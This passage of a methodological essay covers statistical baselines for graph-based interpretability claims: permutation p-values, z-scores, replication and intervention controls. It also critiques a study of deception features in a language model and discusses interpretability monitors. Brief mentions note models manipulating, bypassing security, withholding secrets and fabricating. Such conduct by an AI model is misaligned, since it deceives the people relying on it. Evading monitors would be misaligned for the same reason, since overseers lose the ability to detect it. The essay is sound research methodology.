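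This is consistent with reasoning models being more accurate overall, because learning to check can improve a model even if its longest answers are the ones where it got stuck. The best predictor in the study was the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning, which another language model identified. Choosing the trace with the lowest share from 64 attempts, rather than a random one, raised accuracy on a maths competition by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points.

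Feng and colleagues also edited traces that had ended in a wrong answer and had the model continue from there. Removing the last abandoned branch raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 9.7% to 23.8% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 16.5% to 27.3%. They conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows. But every trace had led to a wrong answer, so a longer excerpt also keeps more of any other mistakes. Removing equally long stretches of other reasoning from the same traces would show how much of the gain comes specifically from removing failed branches.

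## How many random graphs, and how to read the result

Even with a suitable null model, the strength of the evidence depends on how many random graphs, trained models and comparisons the study includes.

### The permutation p-value

Suppose a researcher generates n random graphs, and k of them have a value at least as extreme as the observed one. The permutation p-value is

(k + 1)/(n + 1).

If the observed graph were another draw from the null model, it would be equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 graphs, so its chance of ranking in the top k + 1 would be (k + 1)/(n + 1).

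Many researchers use k/n instead, which can equal zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this usually produces too many false positives. With 20 random graphs and a cut-off of 0.05, the false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The error matters most when researchers run many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, which tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 p-values will be exactly zero even if no gene has an effect, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them.

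The correct formula can never give less than 1/(n + 1).

| Random graphs | Smallest possible p-value | Standard error of a p-value near 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Filan and colleagues used 50 shuffles for most of their networks, so a network that beat every shuffle has a p-value of 0.02. Bertamini and colleagues point out that their p-value of 0.005 is the smallest that 200 random graphs can give, not an estimate. Two hundred graphs are enough for a single test at the 5% level unless the result is close to the cut-off.

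Generating more random graphs does not help if the null model allows few distinct ones. In the example of two triangles and a bridge, six of the 54 graphs with the same degrees match the observed clustering, so the p-value stays near 0.11 however many the researcher generates. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the random graphs all differ from one another and from the original. If some repeat, the formula errs in the safer direction, giving a slightly high p-value.

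The random graphs must also be independent of one another. In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020) ran a common edge-swapping algorithm four times on the gene-regulation network of *E. coli*, generating 10,000 graphs each time. The estimated p-value for one motif ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. The permutation formula cannot give a p-value below 0.0001 with 10,000 graphs, so the lowest figure must come from assuming a shape for the null distribution.

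### Why z-scores mislead

A z-score, the distance from the random average in standard deviations, can separate two results that both beat every random graph. But converting it to a p-value assumes that the random graphs' values follow a normal distribution, an assumption that often fails far from the average. Fodor and colleagues cite a study of protein interactions whose highest reported z-score was 2,011.9. Under a normal distribution, that score would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹, but Fodor and colleagues calculate that no motif in that network could have a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸.

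The normal approximation can fail in both small and large networks. In *Asymptotic Null Distributions of Moran's I and Assortativity in Large Networks* (2026), the approximation worked fairly well at the 5% level for two networks of 33 and 34 nodes, but poorly at the 1% level. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) found a failure that worsened as networks grew. A regression test that ignored differences between individual nodes rejected a true null hypothesis 96% of the time in networks of 100 nodes.

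A z-score also grows with the size of the graph. Suppose two graphs of different sizes have the same density, and each has 5% more clustering than its random versions. The example uses the pooled clustering coefficient, which is proportional to the number of triangles when degrees are fixed. If triangles form almost independently in the random graphs, the standard deviation of the triangle count is about the square root of its mean.

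| | Small graph | Large graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 425 | 1,970 |
| Density | 5% | 5% |
| Average triangles in random graphs | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| Standard deviation | 40 | 400 |
| Observed triangles | 1,680 | 168,000 |
| Observed divided by average | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| z-score | 2 | 20 |

The large graph has under five times as many nodes but 100 times as many triangles, so chance variation is a tenth as large relative to the average. The same relative excess of triangles therefore gives a z-score ten times as high.

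*Analysis of Triplet Motifs in Biological Signed Oriented Graphs* (2018) adjusts for network size by dividing each motif's z-score by the square root of the sum of all the squared z-scores. Scores of 2 and 1 in a small network become 0.89 and 0.45, and so do scores of 20 and 10 in a large one. Researchers can then compare which motifs stand out in each network, but not how strongly.

Very sparse graphs have the opposite problem. Chagnon (2015), in *Characterizing topology of ecological networks along gradients*, found that z-scores approached zero as density fell towards its minimum, probably because the null models had few links to rearrange. A low z-score for a small circuit may have the same cause.

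The spread of the null distribution matters as much as the effect. In the newborn connectomes, the spread of the annealed graphs' scores changed with gestational age, which made a slight decline look like a slight rise. If the spread is very narrow, almost any difference will look extreme. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, 1.79% of the variance in the connectome's activity was nonlinear, compared with an average of 3.23% in the rewired graphs, whose standard deviation was 0.02 percentage points. The difference is only 1.4 percentage points, and both kinds of network are almost entirely linear, but the z-score of about −72 and the ratio of 0.55 make the difference look large.

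A ratio alone doesn't show how often random graphs reach the observed value, so researchers should report the raw difference, the ratio, and the z-score together. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends giving the absolute effect first, then the relative effect, with confidence intervals, and using the p-value only as support.

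A plot of the null distribution is also worth including, because the mean and standard deviation don't show its shape. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, some of the distributions of n-cuts for shuffled networks had two peaks or a long tail. If half the random graphs score near 2 and half near 4, an observed score of 3 has a z-score near zero, even though no random graph scores close to 3.

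### One trained model is one observation

A thousand rewirings of one trained model can show that its graph is unusual, but they can't show whether the result holds for other training seeds, prompts, or feature dictionaries. Filan and colleagues made 250 shuffles for a typical training method but trained only five networks with it, so the sample size for a claim about that method is five.

One result in the larval study depended on a single seed. Therianos tested whether the exact wiring of the calyx, the mushroom body's input zone, helps spread odour signals over more independent dimensions. With the best of three random seeds, the expansion ratio was 1.535, higher than in any of 30 rewired versions. The other two seeds gave 1.318 and 1.406. The average of the three was only 0.66 standard deviations above the rewired average, and Therianos withdrew the claim that the exact wiring mattered.

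Attribution graphs also vary with the dictionary, which defines their nodes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. Many features appeared in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group appeared in almost none.

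The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, and together they covered much the same directions in every dictionary. A graph's total influence may therefore be more reproducible than its topology. For example, one dictionary might represent a group of directions with a single feature that has 12 edges, and another with three features that have four edges each, so only the first graph would have a hub.

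A study of attribution graphs could vary each source separately, as in this design:

| What varies | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 5 models | Whether the result survives retraining |
| Dictionary seed | 3 per model | Whether it depends on which features the dictionary contains |
| Prompt | 40, the same for every model | Whether it holds across inputs |
| Random graph | 200 per observed graph | Whether the preserved properties explain the value |

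This gives 600 observed graphs and 120,000 random ones. For each observed graph, the researcher subtracts the average value for its random graphs from the observed value. Averaging these differences over prompts and dictionaries gives one number for each of the five models, and the main test uses these five numbers. If they average 0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.020, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.055. Treating all 600 graphs as independent could make the standard error up to 11 times too small.

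Five models are close to the minimum, because even if all five differences are positive, a two-sided sign test, which uses only their directions, gives a p-value of 0.06. Six positive differences out of six would give 0.03. Few groups can retrain a large language model that many times, but researchers with only one model can still vary the prompts and dictionaries and limit their conclusion to that model.

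### Counting the hidden tests

Testing six graph measures at ten thresholds makes 60 comparisons. If they were independent and no real effect existed, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Graphs at neighbouring thresholds share most of their edges, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Trying several null models or definitions of clustering adds more comparisons, even if the paper reports only one.

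The simplest correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. With 1,000 random graphs, no result could pass, because the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The researcher would need at least 1,199 random graphs.

*Social balance in directed networks* (2024) handled its 96 correlated tests differently, by raising the z-score cut-off from 2 to 3, 5 and 10. The overall pattern remained. This check is useful, but in a large graph even a small difference can have a z-score above 10.

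It is better to make fewer comparisons. Before looking at the results, the researcher can choose one measure, one threshold and one null model for the main test, and label all other comparisons as exploratory.

If no single threshold is clearly right, the main test can use the whole threshold curve. One option is the area between the observed curve and the average random curve, which is good at detecting a small difference that persists across thresholds. A *max-statistic* test is better at detecting a large difference at only a few thresholds, and it can cover several measures at once. For a similarity graph, it works as follows:

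1. Generate a random correlation matrix and apply all ten thresholds to it. Repeat this for each random version.
2. Convert every value to a z-score, using the random versions' average and standard deviation for that measure and threshold.
3. Record the largest absolute z-score of each random version across all 60 combinations.
4. Count how many of these maxima are at least as large as the observed maximum, and use the permutation formula.

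The z-scores only put the measures on a common scale, so they don't need to follow a normal distribution. Using the same random matrix at every threshold preserves the similarity between neighbouring thresholds. Rewiring separately at each threshold would destroy that similarity. Neither statistic removes a bias that all the thresholds share.

Therianos used a max-statistic test for 105 combinations of neuron group, type of activity pattern and number of patterns. The mushroom body's strongest result had a z-score of 14.7, which would give a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁸ under a normal distribution. But the corrected p-value was 0.002, which with 1,000 rewired graphs means that one of them had a z-score at least as extreme among its own 105 results.

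Another safeguard is to hold out some models for testing. With eight training runs, a researcher could explore freely in three, choose the most promising measure and threshold, and test that choice once in the other five. The researcher then does not need to count every exploratory comparison, but five runs of one architecture cannot show that the result applies to other architectures.

### When the observed graph looks ordinary

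A non-significant result may mean that the graph has no unusual structure, or that it has some the method could not detect. To find out which structures a method can detect, a researcher can plant some in a random graph and run the method on it. Wills and Meyer (2020), in *Metrics for graph comparison*, used a similar approach to test measures of the distance between graphs. They generated random graphs with known features, such as communities or hubs, and checked which measures could distinguish the types.

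To plant modules, the researcher can start with a degree-preserving random graph, assign its nodes to groups, and swap edges until a chosen share of them falls inside the groups. This share sets the strength of the modules. The researcher then runs the entire analysis, including the search for groups and the comparison with random graphs, on perhaps 100 such graphs at each strength. A reasonable detection limit is the weakest strength that the analysis detects at least 80% of the time. With nothing planted, the analysis should report a finding about 5% of the time. If it reports one more often, the method is faulty.

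The detection limit can differ greatly between graphs. In the triangle example, an excess must be about 2.8 standard deviations to be detected 80% of the time. That is 7% more clustering in the small graph and 0.7% in the large one, so a non-significant result in the small graph does not rule out a real excess of several percent.

Researchers have to add the structure before any step that could hide it. For a similarity graph, that means adding a shared signal to the activity of chosen units before calculating the correlations. For circuits, they can train a model that should contain different mechanisms, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with transformers that switch between two rules.

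A p-value above 0.05 does not show that topology makes no difference, even when the method is sensitive. That claim requires an *equivalence test*. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. At the 5% level, the test supports equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus that margin.

Bertamini and colleagues apply this reasoning to their comparisons of newborn connectomes with artificial graphs, and conclude that these comparisons are not evidence of equality. For Watts–Strogatz graphs, the difference of −0.16 under the annealed null model was not significant, but the data could support equivalence only for a margin of at least 0.47. For another type of artificial graph, the difference was 0.01, but the margin had to be at least 0.82 because the results varied more.

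An equivalence test can also find that graphs match because the experiment could not have revealed a difference. Dhiman's comparison of fly wiring with rewired controls had this weakness because it used only a few training steps and too few swaps. A stronger test would include a third network whose wiring is known to make it learn faster or slower on the same task. If that network's loss also matched the others, the experiment would be too short to show whether wiring matters.

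## Which baselines a safety claim should report

Safety researchers use the internal structure of models in several ways, and a false finding has a different cost in each.

Some researchers try to locate a harmful behaviour in a few components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes work in which researchers trace toxic text to particular attention heads and MLP blocks and then disable them. If the components are not specific to the behaviour, disabling them will damage other abilities, and the behaviour may continue through other components.

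Developers also use internal features for monitoring. Anthropic tried attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and bypassing security. A percentile cut-off flags some transcripts whatever the feature represents, so a useful baseline is the number of such episodes found using randomly chosen features. A monitor built on the wrong features could miss dangerous behaviour while its operators believe they are protected.

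Another plan is to confine dangerous knowledge to a module that developers can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method for this. Text on the unwanted subject updates only one set of parameters, and the model learns to handle all other text with those parameters set to zero. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models with many specialised subnetworks. A good modularity score would not show that the module holds all the dangerous knowledge, so a developer who relied on it could release a model that still has some. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses a more direct baseline, a model trained without the unwanted data. With the module removed, the paper's model has nearly the same capabilities as that baseline.

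The broadest claim is that researchers understand a model well enough to deploy it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers how such understanding could become part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. A false claim of understanding could lead to the release of an unsafe model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many interpretability methods also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

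### From the claim to the null model

| Claim | What must stay fixed | Minimum null | Stricter null |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is modular | Layers, node degrees and the method of searching for groups | Rewire edges between each pair of layers, then search again | Also preserve each node's incoming and outgoing strength |
| These features are hubs | Layer order and the number of edges between each pair of layers | Place those edges at random | Shuffle edge weights among equally active features, then prune again |
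| This circuit is special to the behaviour | Number and type of components in each layer | Random circuits with equally active components | Circuits for other behaviours |
| Topology predicts failure | Text length, graph size, confidence and difficulty | A classifier that uses only these | Labels shuffled among cases that match on all of these |
| Training created this structure | Architecture, inputs and method of analysis | The same model before training, with several random starts | Trained weights shuffled within each matrix |

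The null for hubs must let degrees vary. For similarity graphs, the first two rows need random data or random correlation matrices instead of rewired edges. The shuffling in the last row tests whether the arrangement of the trained weights matters, because it keeps their sizes, which can change greatly during training. If the nodes come from a dictionary, each random model needs its own dictionary.

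### An audit of a deception circuit

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for features that control deception in Qwen3-4B. They generated 100 prompts from templates. In their example, the instructions give the model a random string to keep hidden, and the user then asks for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the string. The model could therefore count as deceptive just by following instructions, without saying anything false. A monitor based on the results might flag any conversation about secrets.

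The researchers built attribution graphs and followed the edges from words such as "private" and "hidden" towards the output. They noted features related to secrecy, concealment or negation, and kept those that flipped an answer under *steering* (changing a feature's activation while the model runs). The resulting list had 112 entries, 108 of them distinct. They then studied the ten features that occurred in the most prompts.

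These ten features form a network of positive connections. Two of them, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each feed into six of the ten, or 60%. The reported average of 16% includes these two, and the other eight features average 5%.

Some of this structure is expected because the researchers found the features by following edges, which made the features likely to be connected. Positive edges are also likely among features on one subject, because a feature about hiding tends to write a vector that matches the one a later feature about hiding reads. Ten features about cooking might form a similar network in prompts about food.

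Layer order matters too, because a feature can feed only features in later layers.

| Feature | Layer | Prompts in which it occurs | Features it could feed | Features it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or concealing | 7 | 63 | 9 | 3 |
| Secrets/confidentiality | 8 | 86 | 8 | 6 |
| Obscuring information | 23 | 95 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation and inability | 23 | 91 | 6 | 0 |
| Negation | 24 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
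| Hide/hidden | 26 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Masking or delays | 26 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Darkness and secrecy | 26 | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| Data privacy/secrets | 31 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Layer order prevents features in the last few layers from being hubs by this measure, but it does not by itself explain the two hubs. If the 16 edges were placed at random among the 41 pairs that layer order permits, two or more features would each feed at least six others only about three times in 10,000. "Negation and inability" is also in layer 23 and occurs in nearly as many prompts as "Obscuring information", yet it feeds none of the others.

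This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the edges as independent. The later features have similar meanings, so a feature that feeds one of them will probably feed several. Lim and colleagues also kept only connections that appeared in at least 30 of the 100 prompts, which favours common features. If features occur independently, one found in 63 prompts and another found in 55 will occur together in about 35, and their connection must appear in 87% of those to be kept. If the first feature were found in 95 prompts instead, the connection would need to appear in only 57% of the prompts they share.

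A layer-respecting null model should therefore use all the features in the original graphs, not just these ten. The researcher would shuffle the edge weights between permitted layers, prune the graphs again and apply the 30-prompt rule. A quicker check is to take other layer-23 features that occur in about 95 prompts and count how many of the same six targets each feeds. If many features unrelated to secrecy feed all six, "Obscuring information" is not a hub specific to deception. Lim and colleagues report neither check.

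They tested the features by steering, changing each one by five times its original activation. The table shows the share of answers that switched in the expected direction.

| Features steered | Withheld answers that became revealing after weakening | Revealing answers that became withheld after strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 21% |
| The two hubs | 100% | 17.3% |
| Other pairs from the ten, average | 45.8% | 3.7% |

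Steering the two hubs had nearly the same effect as steering all ten features, which is good evidence that the hubs can affect whether the model reveals the string. But strengthening all ten features made the model reveal the string in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it. If the model originally withheld the string in more than 30% of prompts, strengthening the "deception" features reduced deception overall. Such large changes in either direction may disrupt the instruction to keep a secret.

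The controls were also less active than the features under test. This matters because each change is proportional to the feature's original activation, so steering an inactive feature does nothing. The ten main features were compared with 100 random groups of ten from the rest of the list. On average, 7.1 of the main features occur in a prompt, compared with at most 5.5 of the features in a control group. The two hubs were compared with all 28 pairs of the other eight features. On average, 1.8 of the hubs occur in a prompt, compared with 1.3 of the features in a control pair.

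The p-values are too low as well. Lim and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both comparisons, but the permutation formula cannot give a value below 0.034 with 28 control pairs or 0.0099 with 100 control groups. The 28 pairs are also all drawn from the same eight features, so they are not independent.

All these controls came from the list of deception features. They can show that the hubs have more effect than other features related to secrecy, but not more than features in general. The missing control is a set of equally active features from the same layers, chosen without reference to deception. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a suitable method for a study of private information in language models. For each selected feature, the method samples 20 others from the same layer and dictionary, then changes the model's activity at the same positions and by the same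 amount, but in each sampled feature's direction. The control therefore has the same strength even if the sampled feature was inactive.

The results should also be tested on fresh prompts, because Lim and colleagues used the same 100 prompts to choose the ten features, map their connections and test them. New templates would show whether the findings depend on the original wording. Some prompts should mention secrets without asking the model to keep one, and others should lead it to say something false without mentioning secrets. A finding about instructed deception may carry over to other kinds. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), steering against a direction derived from instructed deception lowered a judge's average score for spontaneous omission from 49.7 to 17.4. At the same strength, six random directions gave scores between 44.7 and 59.9.

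### When a null model is too strict

A strict null model can hide the structure a researcher wants to study. For example, training may create hubs because they are useful, and a degree-preserving null model would then make the hubs' effects look ordinary.

Ecologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s and 1980s over whether competition determines which species live together. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, describes two opposite errors. In the "Narcissus effect", the null model already contains the effect under test, so researchers miss it. In the "Jack Horner effect", the test finds a pattern even in random data. Weiher et al. (1998) note that some null models included so much biology that a significant result became very unlikely.

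Gotelli recommends a null model that excludes the mechanism under test and keeps as much other structure as the data and the biology justify. This is harder for trained networks, because training may have produced both the node degrees and the finer pattern of connections. A researcher can instead use a series of null models that adds one property at a time, as in the study of the larval connectome, and report the step at which the effect disappears.

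*Quantifying randomness in real networks* (Orsini, Mitrović Dankulov and colleagues, 2015) applied such a series to six networks, including the Internet, US air routes and a map of the human brain. The first random graphs matched only each network's average degree. Later ones also matched the distribution of degrees, then how often nodes with particular degrees link to each other, and finally two increasingly detailed measures of clustering. The researchers generated 20 random graphs per network at each step.

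Most of the properties that Orsini and colleagues measured matched the real networks by the last step. The main exceptions were the division of most networks into communities and several properties of the brain map, whose two halves are only weakly connected. Some properties matched much earlier; for the Internet, the degree distribution was enough to reproduce betweenness. Orsini and colleagues conclude that no single null model is preferable in advance, and they recommend investigating where the degrees came from if degrees explain a property.

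That recommendation also addresses the objection about learned hubs. In a hypothetical example, a researcher measures clustering in attribution graphs from one model before and after training, all with the same number of edges.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs with the same edges between layers | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Random graphs that also have the same degrees | 0.12 | 0.29 |
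| Observed graph | 0.12 | 0.30 |

After training, the extra clustering almost disappears when the random graphs have the same degrees as the network. A researcher who used only this stricter null model might conclude that there was nothing to explain. The full table shows that training changed the degrees by creating hubs, and that the new degrees account for nearly all the extra clustering.

How much each step seems to explain can depend on the order of the steps. If hubs tend to belong to one module, adding degrees first will attribute to degrees some of the effect that modules would otherwise explain. The researcher should therefore fix the order in advance, starting with constraints from the architecture and then adding properties that training could have changed.

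### What interventions add

A null model can show that a hub is unusual, but not that it affects the model's behaviour. Even if an intervention shows that effect, the hub's position in the graph may not be the reason for it. For example, changing the activation of "Obscuring information" alters everything the feature influences, including anything outside the ten-feature circuit.

To test the feature's position, a researcher could block only its connections to the six later deception features and repeat the steering. If weakening the feature still made the model reveal the string, those connections would not explain the result. If the effect disappeared, the researcher should also block six equally strong connections to other features in the same layers. The researcher could also steer "Negation and inability" together with "secrets/confidentiality". This pair has one hub instead of two,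 but its features occur in almost as many prompts as the hubs do. Lim and colleagues did not test it because their control pairs excluded both hubs. The two layer-23 features also differ in meaning, so a convincing result would need many such comparisons.

Interventions need matched random targets because almost any large change can alter a model's output. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a language model can adopt, 15% to 31% of random directions had a distinct effect, depending on the layer, compared with 74% to 79% of real features. A consistent change in output is therefore not enough to show that a feature is meaningful.

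Random directions may also be a poor match for real features. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* points out that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to a model's normal patterns of activity. It might therefore disrupt predictions more than a real feature would, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Sampling other features from the same dictionary avoids this problem.

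The comparison with random directions also depends on the strength of the intervention. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also tested prompts on which a model might fabricate information. The average deception score was 6.2 without steering. Strong steering against one direction derived from instructed deception lowered it to 3.7, but six random directions at the same strength gave scores from 3.1 to 11.8. The difference was much clearer at a third of that strength, where the chosen direction gave 1.0 and the random ones gave 4.5 to 7.0. Even so, six random directions cannot give a permutation p-value below 0.14.

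Researchers should also measure the damage to other behaviours. Li and Subramani's clearest case of whole components specific to one task was the group that belonged to a model's addition circuit but not to another task's circuit. On average, disabling these components removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition, but also 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks.

A component may be relevant to a behaviour even if disabling it does not change that behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which several pathways can each produce the same behaviour. For a module that is supposed to contain dangerous knowledge, this is a reason to test whether the knowledge can be recovered after the module is removed, for example through further training.

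### A reporting list

Many of these checks cost little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several null models require no retraining and at most one run of the model on the inputs. The paper exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. For a graph-based claim that supports a safety decision, a reviewer should expect the following:

1. **Claim:** what the nodes and edges represent, and whether the claim is about description, prediction, cause or the effect of training.
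2. **Selection:** how the researchers chose the nodes, threshold and pruning rule, and whether they tested the result on different prompts.
3. **Null models:** what each one preserves, why it suits the claim, and the result at every step from the loosest to the strictest.
4. **Randomisation:** the number of random graphs, the share of edges that moved, and confirmation that the full analysis ran again on each graph.
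5. **Effect size:** the observed value, the null distribution and the raw difference, along with a p-value that the number of random graphs can support.
6. **Replication:** the number of trained models, dictionaries and prompts, and the result for an untrained model if the claim is about training.
7. **Simple alternatives:** for a prediction, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length, graph size, confidence and difficulty.
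8. **Interventions:** for a causal claim, the effect of equally strong changes to matched random targets, and the damage to other behaviours.
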